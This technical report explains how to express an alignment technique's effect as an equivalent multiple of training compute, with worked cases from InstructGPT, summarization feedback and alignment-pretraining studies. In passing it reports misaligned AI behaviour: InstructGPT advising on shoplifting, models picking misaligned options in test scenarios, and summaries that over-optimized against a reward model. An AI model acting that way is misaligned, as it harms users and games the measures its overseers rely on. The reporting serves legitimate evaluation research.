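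The last column corrects for this by dividing by the compute that the curve assigns to each ordinary model's score. Fang and colleagues took the initial rise in the multiplier to mean that retrieval benefits from better models, and the later fall to mean diminishing returns. After the correction, the rise disappears and the multiplier levels off at about 4. The final row is the least certain because its equivalent compute is nearly three times the compute of the largest model. Anyone deriving a multiplier from a fitted curve can make the same check by also reading the untreated model's compute off the curve.

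The multiplier also varied nearly fourfold by subject, which a single figure for the whole exam doesn't show. Its geometric mean across the five budgets was 2.4 for the humanities, 5.8 for science and mathematics, and 9.0 for MMLU's miscellaneous category.

### Putting an interval on the multiplier

The usual way to get an interval is to carry the uncertainty in the fitted constants through to the prediction, as in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025). Applied to the multiplier from a simple power law, and treating the errors as independent, this gives

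σ²(ln M) ≈ (1/β²) × [(σ_L/L)² + (σ₀/L₀)²] + (ln M)² × (σ_β/β)²

Here σ_L, σ₀ and σ_β are the standard errors of the treated score, the baseline score at the same compute, and the exponent. The final term grows with M, so extrapolation adds a lot of uncertainty. A 10% standard error in the exponent alone makes a multiplier of 5 uncertain by a factor of about 1.2, and a multiplier of 1,300 uncertain by a factor of about 2.

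This formula assumes that the curve has the right shape and that the data single out one best fit. Resampling the ladder and refitting the curve many times gives a spread of curves, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns that this spread understates the uncertainty because it leaves out how far a new model's score may fall from the curve. The paper recommends measuring prediction errors on models in the direction of the extrapolation. For a compute equivalent, that means setting aside the largest baseline models and checking how well a curve fitted to the smaller ones predicts their scores.

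Quite different curves may also fit the same ladder almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published ladders, then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest training budget, the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Some of the spread arose because the standard method had not found the best fit. But even on synthetic data, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend considering the whole range of near-best curves instead of relying on one.

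A good statistical fit does little to ensure that the multiplier is accurate. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that modern training methods were 3,360 times as efficient at 2023 compute budgets as LSTMs, an older type of network. Their scaling exponents were 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.001. When they narrowed or widened the gap between the exponents by a quarter, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. They expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the assumed loss floor and the dataset, which the intervals don't account for.

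Long extrapolations sometimes succeed. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from an open project for training language models, a forecast registered in advance predicted the final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run itself. On the Chinchilla curve, an error of 0.2% at a loss of 2.0 would change the equivalent compute by only about 9%. But Marin's ladder is also one of the four on which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging curves, so one accurate forecast does not show that the data ruled out the other curves.

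### Matching the baseline to the treated model

The multiplier includes the effect of every difference between the treated model and the ladder, whether or not the technique caused it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* describes the usual requirement that a ladder's models share an architecture and a training distribution, and differ only in size and amount of data. If an alignment technique changes the pretraining data, that change should be the only other difference between the treated model and the ladder.

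Tuning needs the same care. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 model sizes, separately for each architecture. They also tested dropout, which earlier work recommended for LSTMs, and found that it raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5. If their fitted LSTM curve holds at those losses, which are higher than the ones they fitted, the difference is equivalent to about eight times the compute. Using dropout without checking it could have inflated the transformer's apparent gain by that factor.

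Prompts can matter even more. In results collected by Davidson and colleagues, adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved performance on one language benchmark as much as increasing training compute more than 26-fold. If a team gives such examples to the treated model but not to the baseline models, it may mistake the effect of the prompt for the effect of the technique.

Researchers who cannot train their own ladder of models sometimes build one from released models, but these differ in many ways besides compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analysed thousands of released models and found that pretrained models with more compute often scored lower than ones with less. If the baseline curve rises and falls, the same score can correspond to several values of equivalent compute. The best scores after post-training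 rose much more steadily with compute and followed a sigmoid. In mathematics, however, that sigmoid kept moving up as new models came out, so a baseline made from older models would count the field's general progress as part of a new technique's gain.

It also helps to apply the technique to several models, so that one unusual model has less influence on the result. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) fits one curve to base models and another to the same kind of models with a post-training technique applied. The horizontal distance between two such curves gives the multiplier at each budget.

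Training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, so the ratio of two models' parameters equals the ratio of their training compute only when both are trained on the same number of tokens. For example, the 9-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's coding system AlphaCode has about 31 times as many parameters as the 300-million-parameter version, but took over 100 times the compute to train. If developers follow the Chinchilla rule and increase tokens in proportion to parameters, a model with ten times the parameters takes 100 times the compute.

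Training every model on the same amount of text makes the two ratios equal but weakens the baseline. Google trained all its PaLM models on 780 billion tokens. For the largest, with 540 billion parameters, that is about 1.4 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla rule. Dividing compute so poorly between parameters and tokens inflates the multiplier of any technique that beats the baseline.

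### The 2023 survey of capability gains

The survey by Davidson and colleagues is still the fullest published use of compute-equivalent gains. It sorts the improvements that developers make after pretraining into five kinds. Its figures come from models released between about 2020 and 2023, so they are mainly of historical interest.

| Kind of improvement | Example | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
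| Tools | Training a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and mathematics, none on translation |
| Prompting | Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks |
| Scaffolding | A program that has the model search through and test possible solutions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark |
| Choosing solutions | A second model picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark |
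| Data | Further training on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on easier benchmarks, over 67 on harder mathematics |

Most of the gains were above 5x, and many were above 20x. The further training usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, though some methods greatly increased the compute needed to run the model.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. Where possible, they looked for cases where a smaller model with the improvement beat a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is then a lower bound on the gain, and calculating it doesn't require fitting a curve. Most of the figures in the table are bounds of this kind.

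Where this was not possible, they assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute. In one case, a model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 percentage points higher on a mathematics test, while a better way of checking solutions added 8 points. Interpolating between the two measured models, they estimated the gain from better checking as 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute. In another case, ten times the compute added 15 points and the improvement added 39, so they extrapolated a gain of about 400, which they call very uncertain.

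On a difficult mathematics benchmark, the straight-line method gave a gain of 1,700 for training on scientific papers, and 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates "implausibly high" and suspect that the straight line misrepresents how scores change with compute.

The estimates also depended on the baseline models. The gains of 9 or more for step-by-step reasoning came from PaLM. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with models from Anthropic, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. They attribute the drop partly to PaLM's lack of training data and partly to the new benchmarks, which involved less mathematics. On the eighth benchmark, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the formula produced a gain of 0.05 even though step-by-step reasoning greatly helped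 the larger model. They dismiss that figure as meaningless.

Davidson and colleagues generally kept the highest gain they could find on each benchmark, and the original researchers may have favoured tests on which their methods did well. Both would push the estimates upward. Davidson and colleagues also doubted that the gains from several improvements could simply be multiplied together. Gundlach and colleagues later tested this for changes to architecture and training. The changes together gave a gain of 7.9, while the product of their separate gains was 21.7.

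The survey also excluded many fairness, alignment and safety benchmarks as less related to capabilities, so it contains little direct evidence about alignment techniques, apart from a few outcomes such as truthfulness and following instructions.

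## Counting compute when pretraining is only part of it

So far, both quantities in the compute multiplier have been pretraining compute. That works for a technique that only changes the pretraining data. But most alignment techniques are applied after pretraining, and some increase the compute needed each time the model is used. A team has to decide which of these kinds of compute to count, and count the same ones for the ordinary models.

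### What belongs on each side

The denominator should include all the one-off compute a technique requires: the extra training, the generation of any answers to train on, and the training of any helper models, such as a reward model that scores answers. Davidson and colleagues left this compute out of the ratio and listed it beside each gain, which made little difference for the techniques of 2020 to 2023. InstructGPT's extra training used about 0.3% of its pretraining compute. The method in the survey that used the most compute, further training on scientific papers, took about 10%, which would lower a gain of 5 to 4.5.

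Post-training can now take much more compute. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, published the resources used at each stage for Olmo 3, an open family of models. At 32 billion parameters, turning the base model into an ordinary assistant took 0.6% of the chip-hours used to make the base model. Turning it into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering, took 8.6%. (Both percentages are calculated from their totals.) Most of the energy for the reasoning model's post-training went into generating answers for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and gets rewards for good answers.

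Those figures cover only the final runs. For Olmo 3, experiments and failed runs used 82% of the chip time, excluding synthetic data. The share was 68.5% for pretraining but 97% for a stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. If such a stage uses 1% as much compute as pretraining when only final runs are counted, it uses about 11% as much when experiments are included for both. A developer that adopts a finished recipe avoids much of this experimentation, so a team can reasonably leave experiments out if it says so.

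The ordinary models need standard post-training too. If only the treated model has had it, the multiplier includes the effects of standard post-training as well as those of the technique. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) suggests an even stricter baseline. Extrapolating from a fitted scaling law, it estimates that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning is about 20% for a model of 50 million parameters and 28% for one of 680 million. An ordinary developer with a larger budget would therefore spend some of it on reinforcement learning, and a baseline that puts it all into pretraining makes the technique look better than it should.

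The compute used each time the model runs is the hardest to fit into the ratio, because the total depends on how much people use the model. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, having a second model pick the best of 100 answers gave a gain in mathematics equivalent to over 26 times the training compute, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce. A FLOP count also leaves out human labour. One method in the survey relied on 800,000 labels for individual reasoning steps, which would take over 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

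### How the multiplier shrinks

All figures in this example are invented. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 10^24 FLOP and applies an alignment technique, and the result is as safe as an ordinary model pretrained with five times as much compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, the treated model has about 91 billion parameters and the ordinary one about 204 billion. Both get the same standard post-training, which takes 0.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the smaller model and 0.45 × 10^24 for the larger. The technique itself uses 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and the ordinary model produces 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime.

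| Costs counted | With technique (10^24 FLOP) | Ordinary model (10^24 FLOP) | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Pretraining and standard post-training | 1.2 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| All training, including the technique | 1.5 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| All training and lifetime use, answers equally long | 3.3 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| The same, if the technique doubles the length of answers | 5.2 | 9.5 | 1.9 |
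| The same, if it makes answers ten times as long | 19.8 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

The technique stops saving compute once it makes answers more than about 4.4 times as long. With heavier use, that limit falls towards 2.2, the ratio of the two models' sizes, because running the models starts to take more compute than training them. Since lifetime use is a guess, publishing the multiplier for all training, 3.6, alongside the compute per answer is more informative.

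The same number of FLOP can also cost different amounts of money. To convert compute to dollars, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of those ranges, each operation costs twice as much in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

### The estimated gain from reasoning models

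In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the compute-equivalent gain from the first reasoning models. The estimate concerns capabilities, but it raises a problem that applies to any alignment technique that makes a model think longer.

The researchers fitted a sigmoid relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They then compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which they took to be the same model after reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. They calculated from the sigmoid that this improvement was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 9. They thought the reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models without reasoning training. Counting the full 20% would lower the gain to 7.5 times.

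They repeated the exercise on two mathematics benchmarks and with other OpenAI models, and also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of around 10. With its largest thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as high on one of the mathematics benchmarks as on GPQA Diamond.

The gain also tended to be larger when the model could generate more tokens. Even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and extended thinking multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Epoch AI roughly estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed equally, so a total gain of 10 would be the product of two gains of about 3.2.

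By those counts, the thinking model wrote roughly 20 to 60 times as many tokens as its predecessor. Under the Chinchilla rule, an ordinary model with ten times the training compute would use only about 3.2 times as much compute per token. With heavy use, the larger ordinary model would therefore need less compute overall, assuming anyone could build it. Epoch AI points out that for very large gains the equivalent model may be impossible to build, because there isn't enough text to train it.

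A multiplier for a technique like this is hard to interpret without its token limit, and the number of tokens needed to reach a given score also falls over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December.

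The estimate has other weaknesses. Outsiders can't be sure which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from. The later GPT models had better algorithms as well as more compute, so the baseline curve is too steep and the estimate probably understates the gain.

### Why pretraining compute is a weaker yardstick

Pretraining compute was a good guide to a model's abilities when it made up 90–99% of all training compute. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, describes several practices that have weakened this connection, including distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. The multiplier is a little under 33 if only the student's compute counts, and slightly below 1 if the teacher's is included. When one teacher trains many students,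 the fairest figure is between the two.

Synthetic data causes the same difficulty, and many alignment techniques train on text written by a stronger model. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pretraining compute budget, not counting the compute used to train GPT-4o, which wrote it. Reward models can also take a lot of compute, since a developer may generate millions of answers to train one.

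The compute used for reinforcement learning has grown especially fast. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used more than ten times as much on o3 as on o1. Estimates can differ widely even for a well-documented model. The same paper puts the reinforcement learning compute of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an open model, at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, while Epoch AI puts it at 20%. Counting this compute would lower a multiplier of 5 to 4.8 under the first estimate and 4.2 under the second.

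Most leading developers don't publish their training budgets. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that people tend to overestimate these budgets, and that most Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the error cancels out of M, but if they overestimate only the treated model's compute by a factor of three, M comes out three times too low.

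### Substitutes for compute

Models with secret compute budgets can still be compared by pretraining loss. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses and proposed that developers use loss as a common measure. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The Japanese site oaoage, in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the loss curves but not their levels.

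A general capability index can replace compute on the horizontal axis. Researchers would plot the safety outcome against the index for ordinary models and report how many points more capable an ordinary model must be to match the treated one. This includes the effects of post-training and needs no compute estimates, but it no longer shows how much compute the gain is worth. Converting points to time doesn't solve that problem. On the Epoch AI index, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Three points are therefore worth about two and a half months of progress at the first rate, or six months at the second.

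Results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three capability measures but not on a fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools.

The release date of an equally good ordinary model is even easier to find. If that model came out six months later, the technique would count as worth six months of progress. But data, algorithms and post-training, probably including safety training, also improved during those months, so the later model is hardly an untreated baseline.

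Converting months into compute adds a lot of uncertainty because estimates of the rate of progress differ widely. Ho and colleagues found a rate of about 3-fold a year for pretraining, which makes six months of algorithmic progress equivalent to 1.7 times the compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI risk research institute MIRI, gives 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025, including post-training. At the top of that range, six months are equivalent to 7.7 times the compute. The pace can also change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

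For an alignment technique, a series of small models of increasing size, each with known training compute, still seems better than any of these substitutes. The substitutes are most useful when only commercial models are available.

### Why multipliers don't simply multiply

Developers usually combine several techniques. Multiplying their separate gains gives the combined gain only if each technique lowers the error by the same proportion whether or not the others are present.

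In the earlier invented example, ordinary models fail on 20% of prompts, and ten times the compute halves that rate. A technique that halves the rate therefore has M = 10. If two such techniques prevent the same failures, using both still leaves a rate of 10% and M = 10. If each halves the failures that remain after the other is applied, the rate falls to 5% and M is 100, the product of the two values. If they prevent entirely different failures, the rate falls to zero and no amount of compute is equivalent.

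Measured gains have tended to overlap, as in the training changes that Gundlach and colleagues found to be worth 7.9 together rather than 21.7. The most detailed attempt to allow for this across many techniques comes from Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, a write-up for SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk assessment. They raise the smaller of two gains to a power c, which they call composability:

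combined gain = larger gain × (smaller gain)^c

The gains multiply fully when c = 1, and the smaller one adds nothing when c = 0. For example, the paper puts the gain from worked examples in the prompt at 26, the gain from step-by-step reasoning at 3, and c at 0.5, which gives a combined gain of 45 rather than the full product of 78. These inputs are rough judgements, and the paper describes the composability values as "highly subjective".

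To combine categories of enhancement, such as tools and prompting, they rank the categories by gain, raise each gain to an exponent, and multiply the results. The exponent is 1 for the largest gain and shrinks by a factor of 0.6 at each step down, so the exponents run 1, 0.6, 0.36 and so on. Their final totals for the five categories are 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which combine to about 45,000 by this formula. Simply multiplying them would give about 860 million. The factor of 0.6 is also a guess. The combined gain grows about 10-fold a year with 0.6, but 4-fold with 0.3 and 40-fold with 0.8.

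They could check only one combination, LATS with ReAct, which are both programs for running a model as an agent. On a question-answering benchmark, they estimated gains of about 400 for LATS, 4 for ReAct and 1,850 for the two together. The combined gain is slightly more than the product of the separate gains, although they had expected the two techniques to overlap heavily. All three estimates assume that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so this is weak evidence that the techniques reinforce each other.

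Running costs can also rule out a combination of methods that otherwise looks promising. Lifland and colleagues exclude anything that makes a model more than 100 times as expensive to run, and two methods that each multiply the cost by 20 could together exceed that limit. They conclude that forecasting combined gains requires experiments. For two alignment techniques, the simplest such experiment compares four versions of a model: one with neither technique, one with each alone, and one with both.

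## Worked case: gains from human feedback and alignment data

The best-known finding that resembles a compute equivalent comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 language model trained on human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the ordinary GPT-3 with 175 billion. They concluded that human feedback had made the models more helpful than a hundredfold increase in size would have. They didn't calculate a compute multiplier, but their results are enough to derive several.

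### The InstructGPT experiment

The team began with GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the models to imitate these answers. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine answers to 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the models further with reinforcement learning.

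For the main test, the contractors compared answers to prompts from OpenAI customers whose data was not used in training. At 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. To compare sizes, the team measured how often each model's answers beat those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate the written answers. The smallest InstructGPT did so more often than the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

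*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports training every model size on 300 billion tokens, so the compute ratio between two models is almost the same as their size ratio. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.38 × 10^21 FLOP for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 3.14 × 10^23 for the largest, a ratio of 132.

If people like GPT-3's answers more as the model grows, an ordinary GPT-3 would need more than 132 times the compute to match the small InstructGPT. There was no larger GPT-3 to test, so this comparison gives only a lower bound, M > 132. The survey by Davidson and colleagues gives a bound of 3,900 for following instructions, which this comparison can't support on its own.

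Even the bound of 132 depends on the baseline and on which compute is counted. The largest GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so an ordinary model with a better balance of parameters and data could have matched it with less compute. The small InstructGPT also relied on a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and a GPT-3 of about that size took 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP to pretrain, five times as much as the small InstructGPT. Counting all of that compute as part of the technique lowers the bound to about 22. A developer that already had a suitable model, as OpenAI did, could reasonably leave that compute out.

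Feedback training for the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. This share is larger than the 0.3% in the survey, but it hardly changes M.

### What the contractors preferred

GPT-3 learned to continue text and often failed to treat a prompt as a request. When asked in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more story prompts. A model can lose a comparison with another model because of such failures without being less safe.

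A fairer baseline would have some training in following instructions. Teaching the largest GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, 0.13% of its pretraining compute, so an ordinary developer would have little reason to skip it. Ouyang and colleagues claim that the small InstructGPT beat GPT-3, but not that it beat the large model trained this way. Against that baseline, M for preference could be far below 132.

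Instruction training in general doesn't explain the whole gain, though. The team also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks phrased as instructions, and the contractors still preferred InstructGPT's outputs to that model's 78% of the time.

The preference score also combines usefulness with safety. While producing the training data, the contractors put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful. In the final tests they were supposed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. But most kinds of harm on their checklist, which included violent content and insults to protected groups, came up too rarely in customers' prompts to show a difference between the models, so the preference multiplier probably reflects mostly helpfulness.

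Being more helpful can make a model less safe. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT gave several suggestions, while GPT-3 only listed more questions.

### Different multipliers from the same models

The paper also has automatic scores for truthfulness and toxicity at all three sizes. The truthfulness scores come from TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and the toxicity scores come from completions of 5,000 prompts, many of them toxic. The multipliers in the table are derived from these scores and don't appear in the paper.

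| Outcome | GPT-3 (1.3B, 6B, 175B) | InstructGPT (1.3B, 6B, 175B) | M at 1.3B | M at 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, with example questions and answers in the prompt | 31.2%, 22.0%, 28.4% | 29.7%, 47.6%, 71.2% | Undefined: no steady trend | Undefined: no steady trend |
| Truthful and informative, same prompt | 19.3%, 18.6%, 25.1% | 28.5%, 46.4%, 68.9% | Over 132 | Over 26 |
| Truthful, when told to avoid common myths | 34.0%, 41.4%, 57.0% | 35.5%, 73.3%, 81.5% | 1.4 | Over 26 |
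| Toxicity, when told to be respectful | 0.211, 0.232, 0.233 | 0.179, 0.204, 0.196 | None: scale doesn't help | None: scale doesn't help |
| Toxicity, with no instruction | 0.228, 0.229, 0.231 | 0.228, 0.227, 0.234 | Undefined: flat | Undefined: flat |

Only the third row has a baseline that improves at every step. In that row, the small InstructGPT falls between the two smaller GPT-3 models, and interpolating on the logarithm of compute gives M = 1.4. Its lead over GPT-3 at the same size is 1.5 percentage points, well within sampling error, so the true gain could easily be zero. The 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT beats the largest GPT-3, which had 26 times the compute.

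Human feedback lowered toxicity by 12–16% at equal compute when the prompt asked for respectful text. That improvement has no compute equivalent, because the larger GPT-3 models were slightly more toxic than the smallest. When the prompt asked for biased and offensive text, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 at every size. At 6 billion parameters, InstructGPT's toxicity score was 0.512, compared with 0.261 for GPT-3.

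The gains also depend on details of the training recipe. The InstructGPT results above come from a version that mixed some pretraining into the reinforcement learning, which reduced the drop in scores on standard benchmarks. On the first row's test, the smallest model answered 54.6% of questions truthfully without the mixing and 29.7% with it. At 175 billion parameters, the two versions differed by only about four percentage points.

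The models trained only on written answers make a better baseline for that test because their scores rose with compute, from 32.4% to 43.6% to 51.5%. Against this baseline, InstructGPT has M of about 5 at 6 billion parameters and below 1 at 1.3 billion. The smallest version without the mixing narrowly beats the largest baseline model, so its M is above 132. These figures are imprecise because each kind of model was trained only once at each size, but they vary too widely to quote 132 as the general gain from human feedback.

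### An earlier comparison with a stronger baseline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, another OpenAI team (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They compared these models with ones trained for the same task on human-written summaries. This baseline avoids the main problem with using plain GPT-3.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the original human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The team trained each model on 200 to 300 billion tokens, so the larger model used about 7 to 15 times as much compute. M for preference is therefore above roughly 10. This bound is lower than InstructGPT's mainly because the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

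The feedback models had learned to write longer summaries, which people tend to prefer. Controlling for length lowered their scores by about 5 percentage points, which would still leave the small model well ahead. The human data is a larger source of uncertainty. Contractors spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues couldn't afford to have them spend as long writing high-quality summaries for the supervised models. Some of the gain may therefore come from better data rather than from learning through comparisons.

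The gain also depended on how heavily the team trained against the reward model. Light training improved the summaries, but people liked them less after much heavier training, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. A multiplier for human feedback therefore applies only to a particular amount of training against the reward model.

In one study, doubling the number of human comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, while doubling its parameters raised it by about 1.8%. Doubling the model's size thus improved accuracy about as much as tripling the human data. This rough equivalence comes from reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters and may not hold outside that range.

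Summary quality is barely a safety outcome, although the contractors also rated factual accuracy separately, and human feedback improved it. Both OpenAI studies are now mainly of historical interest. An updated version would compare a small model trained with a new alignment technique to larger models with standard post-training. The closest controlled experiments from 2026 instead keep model size fixed and change the pretraining data.

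### Alignment data at one model size

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether text about AI behaviour influences the behaviour of models trained on it. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, which takes about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP per model by the usual formula. One was trained on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two others, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AIs in these documents behaved well in one model's data and badly in the other's.

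The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time on scenarios related to the synthetic documents. The rate was 31% with filtering, 51% with documents about misaligned AIs and 9% with documents about aligned ones. On scenarios that the synthetic documents didn't cover, the documents about aligned AIs lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

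The timing of the aligned documents made little difference. Adding them only during a final billion tokens, half of which were synthetic, lowered the base model's rate of misaligned choices to about 1%. After identical post-training and with no system prompt (standing instructions to the model), that model chose misaligned options 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had seen aligned documents throughout and 35% for the ordinary one.

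The team also tested three released models of about the same size:

| Model after post-training | Misaligned choices, no system prompt | Misaligned choices, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Llama-2 7B | 44.1% | 18.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 17.3% | 7.7% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 15.2% | 13.3% |

Meta's Llama-2 7B trained on about four times as many tokens as the team's own models, using about four times the compute. Without a system prompt, it did worse than the team's ordinary model, but with one it did much better. The Allen Institute for AI's two OLMo models came close to or beat the model trained with aligned documents. These comparisons control for size but not for data or post-training, so they can't measure how much compute the aligned documents are worth. They show that other changes to the training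 recipe can have effects just as large.

### When to introduce safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied the timing of these interventions. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, starting with text screened for safety. After 0%, 20% or 60% of training, they introduced harmful material rewritten to explain its dangers, along with examples of refusing harmful requests. In some runs they also marked harmful text with a tag. A fourth model saw only the screened text.

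With ordinary text generation, the base models that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of training were the hardest to provoke into harmful answers, and the model trained only on screened text was the easiest. The pattern was similar after instruction training. After further training on harmless mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, starting the safety data at 20% worked best.

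When the team used a search method called SafeBeam, it was instead best to introduce the data from the beginning. SafeBeam follows ten possible continuations at once and drops those most likely to lead to the harmful tag. This takes roughly ten times as much compute per answer as following a single continuation, so any multiplier for SafeBeam should be reported alongside that extra compute.

All of the runs used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, but their safety differed depending on when safety data was introduced and how the models generated text. Safety data in pretraining would therefore have several multipliers, even for a single outcome. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models given safety data earlier also saw more of it, but point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer.

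### The missing baseline runs

Neither study supports an estimate of a compute multiplier, because each used only one model size. *Alignment Pretraining* includes an ordinary model for comparison. Sam and colleagues did not train a model on unscreened text without the safety data, so they would need one even to measure the gain at equal compute.

*Alignment Pretraining* tested checkpoints saved during the last stage of pretraining, but these can't replace a ladder of completed runs. The data changed at the start of that stage, and an unfinished run is usually worse than a completed run with the same compute.

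A proper ladder would need new ordinary models at several sizes. The team estimates that each full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a 0.7-billion-parameter model would need a hundredth of the compute, and a 2.2-billion-parameter model would need a tenth. If cost scales with compute, training both sizes with and without the aligned documents would cost about $8,000, and adding one 22-billion-parameter model at the top of the ladder would cost about $350,000.

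The low-compute runs might be enough. If ordinary models became more aligned with size, and the treated 2.2-billion-parameter model did better than the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter one, M would be above 10. But there is a good chance that ordinary models would not improve with size. Guessing gives a misalignment rate of 50% on this test, and the ordinary base model scored 45%, so smaller models may do no better than chance. Held and colleagues also found that most risky tendencies stayed flat or became stronger as ordinary models grew. If the ordinary models did not improve, the drop from 45% to 9% at equal compute would remain the best description of the gain.

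### Curated data and "effective scale"

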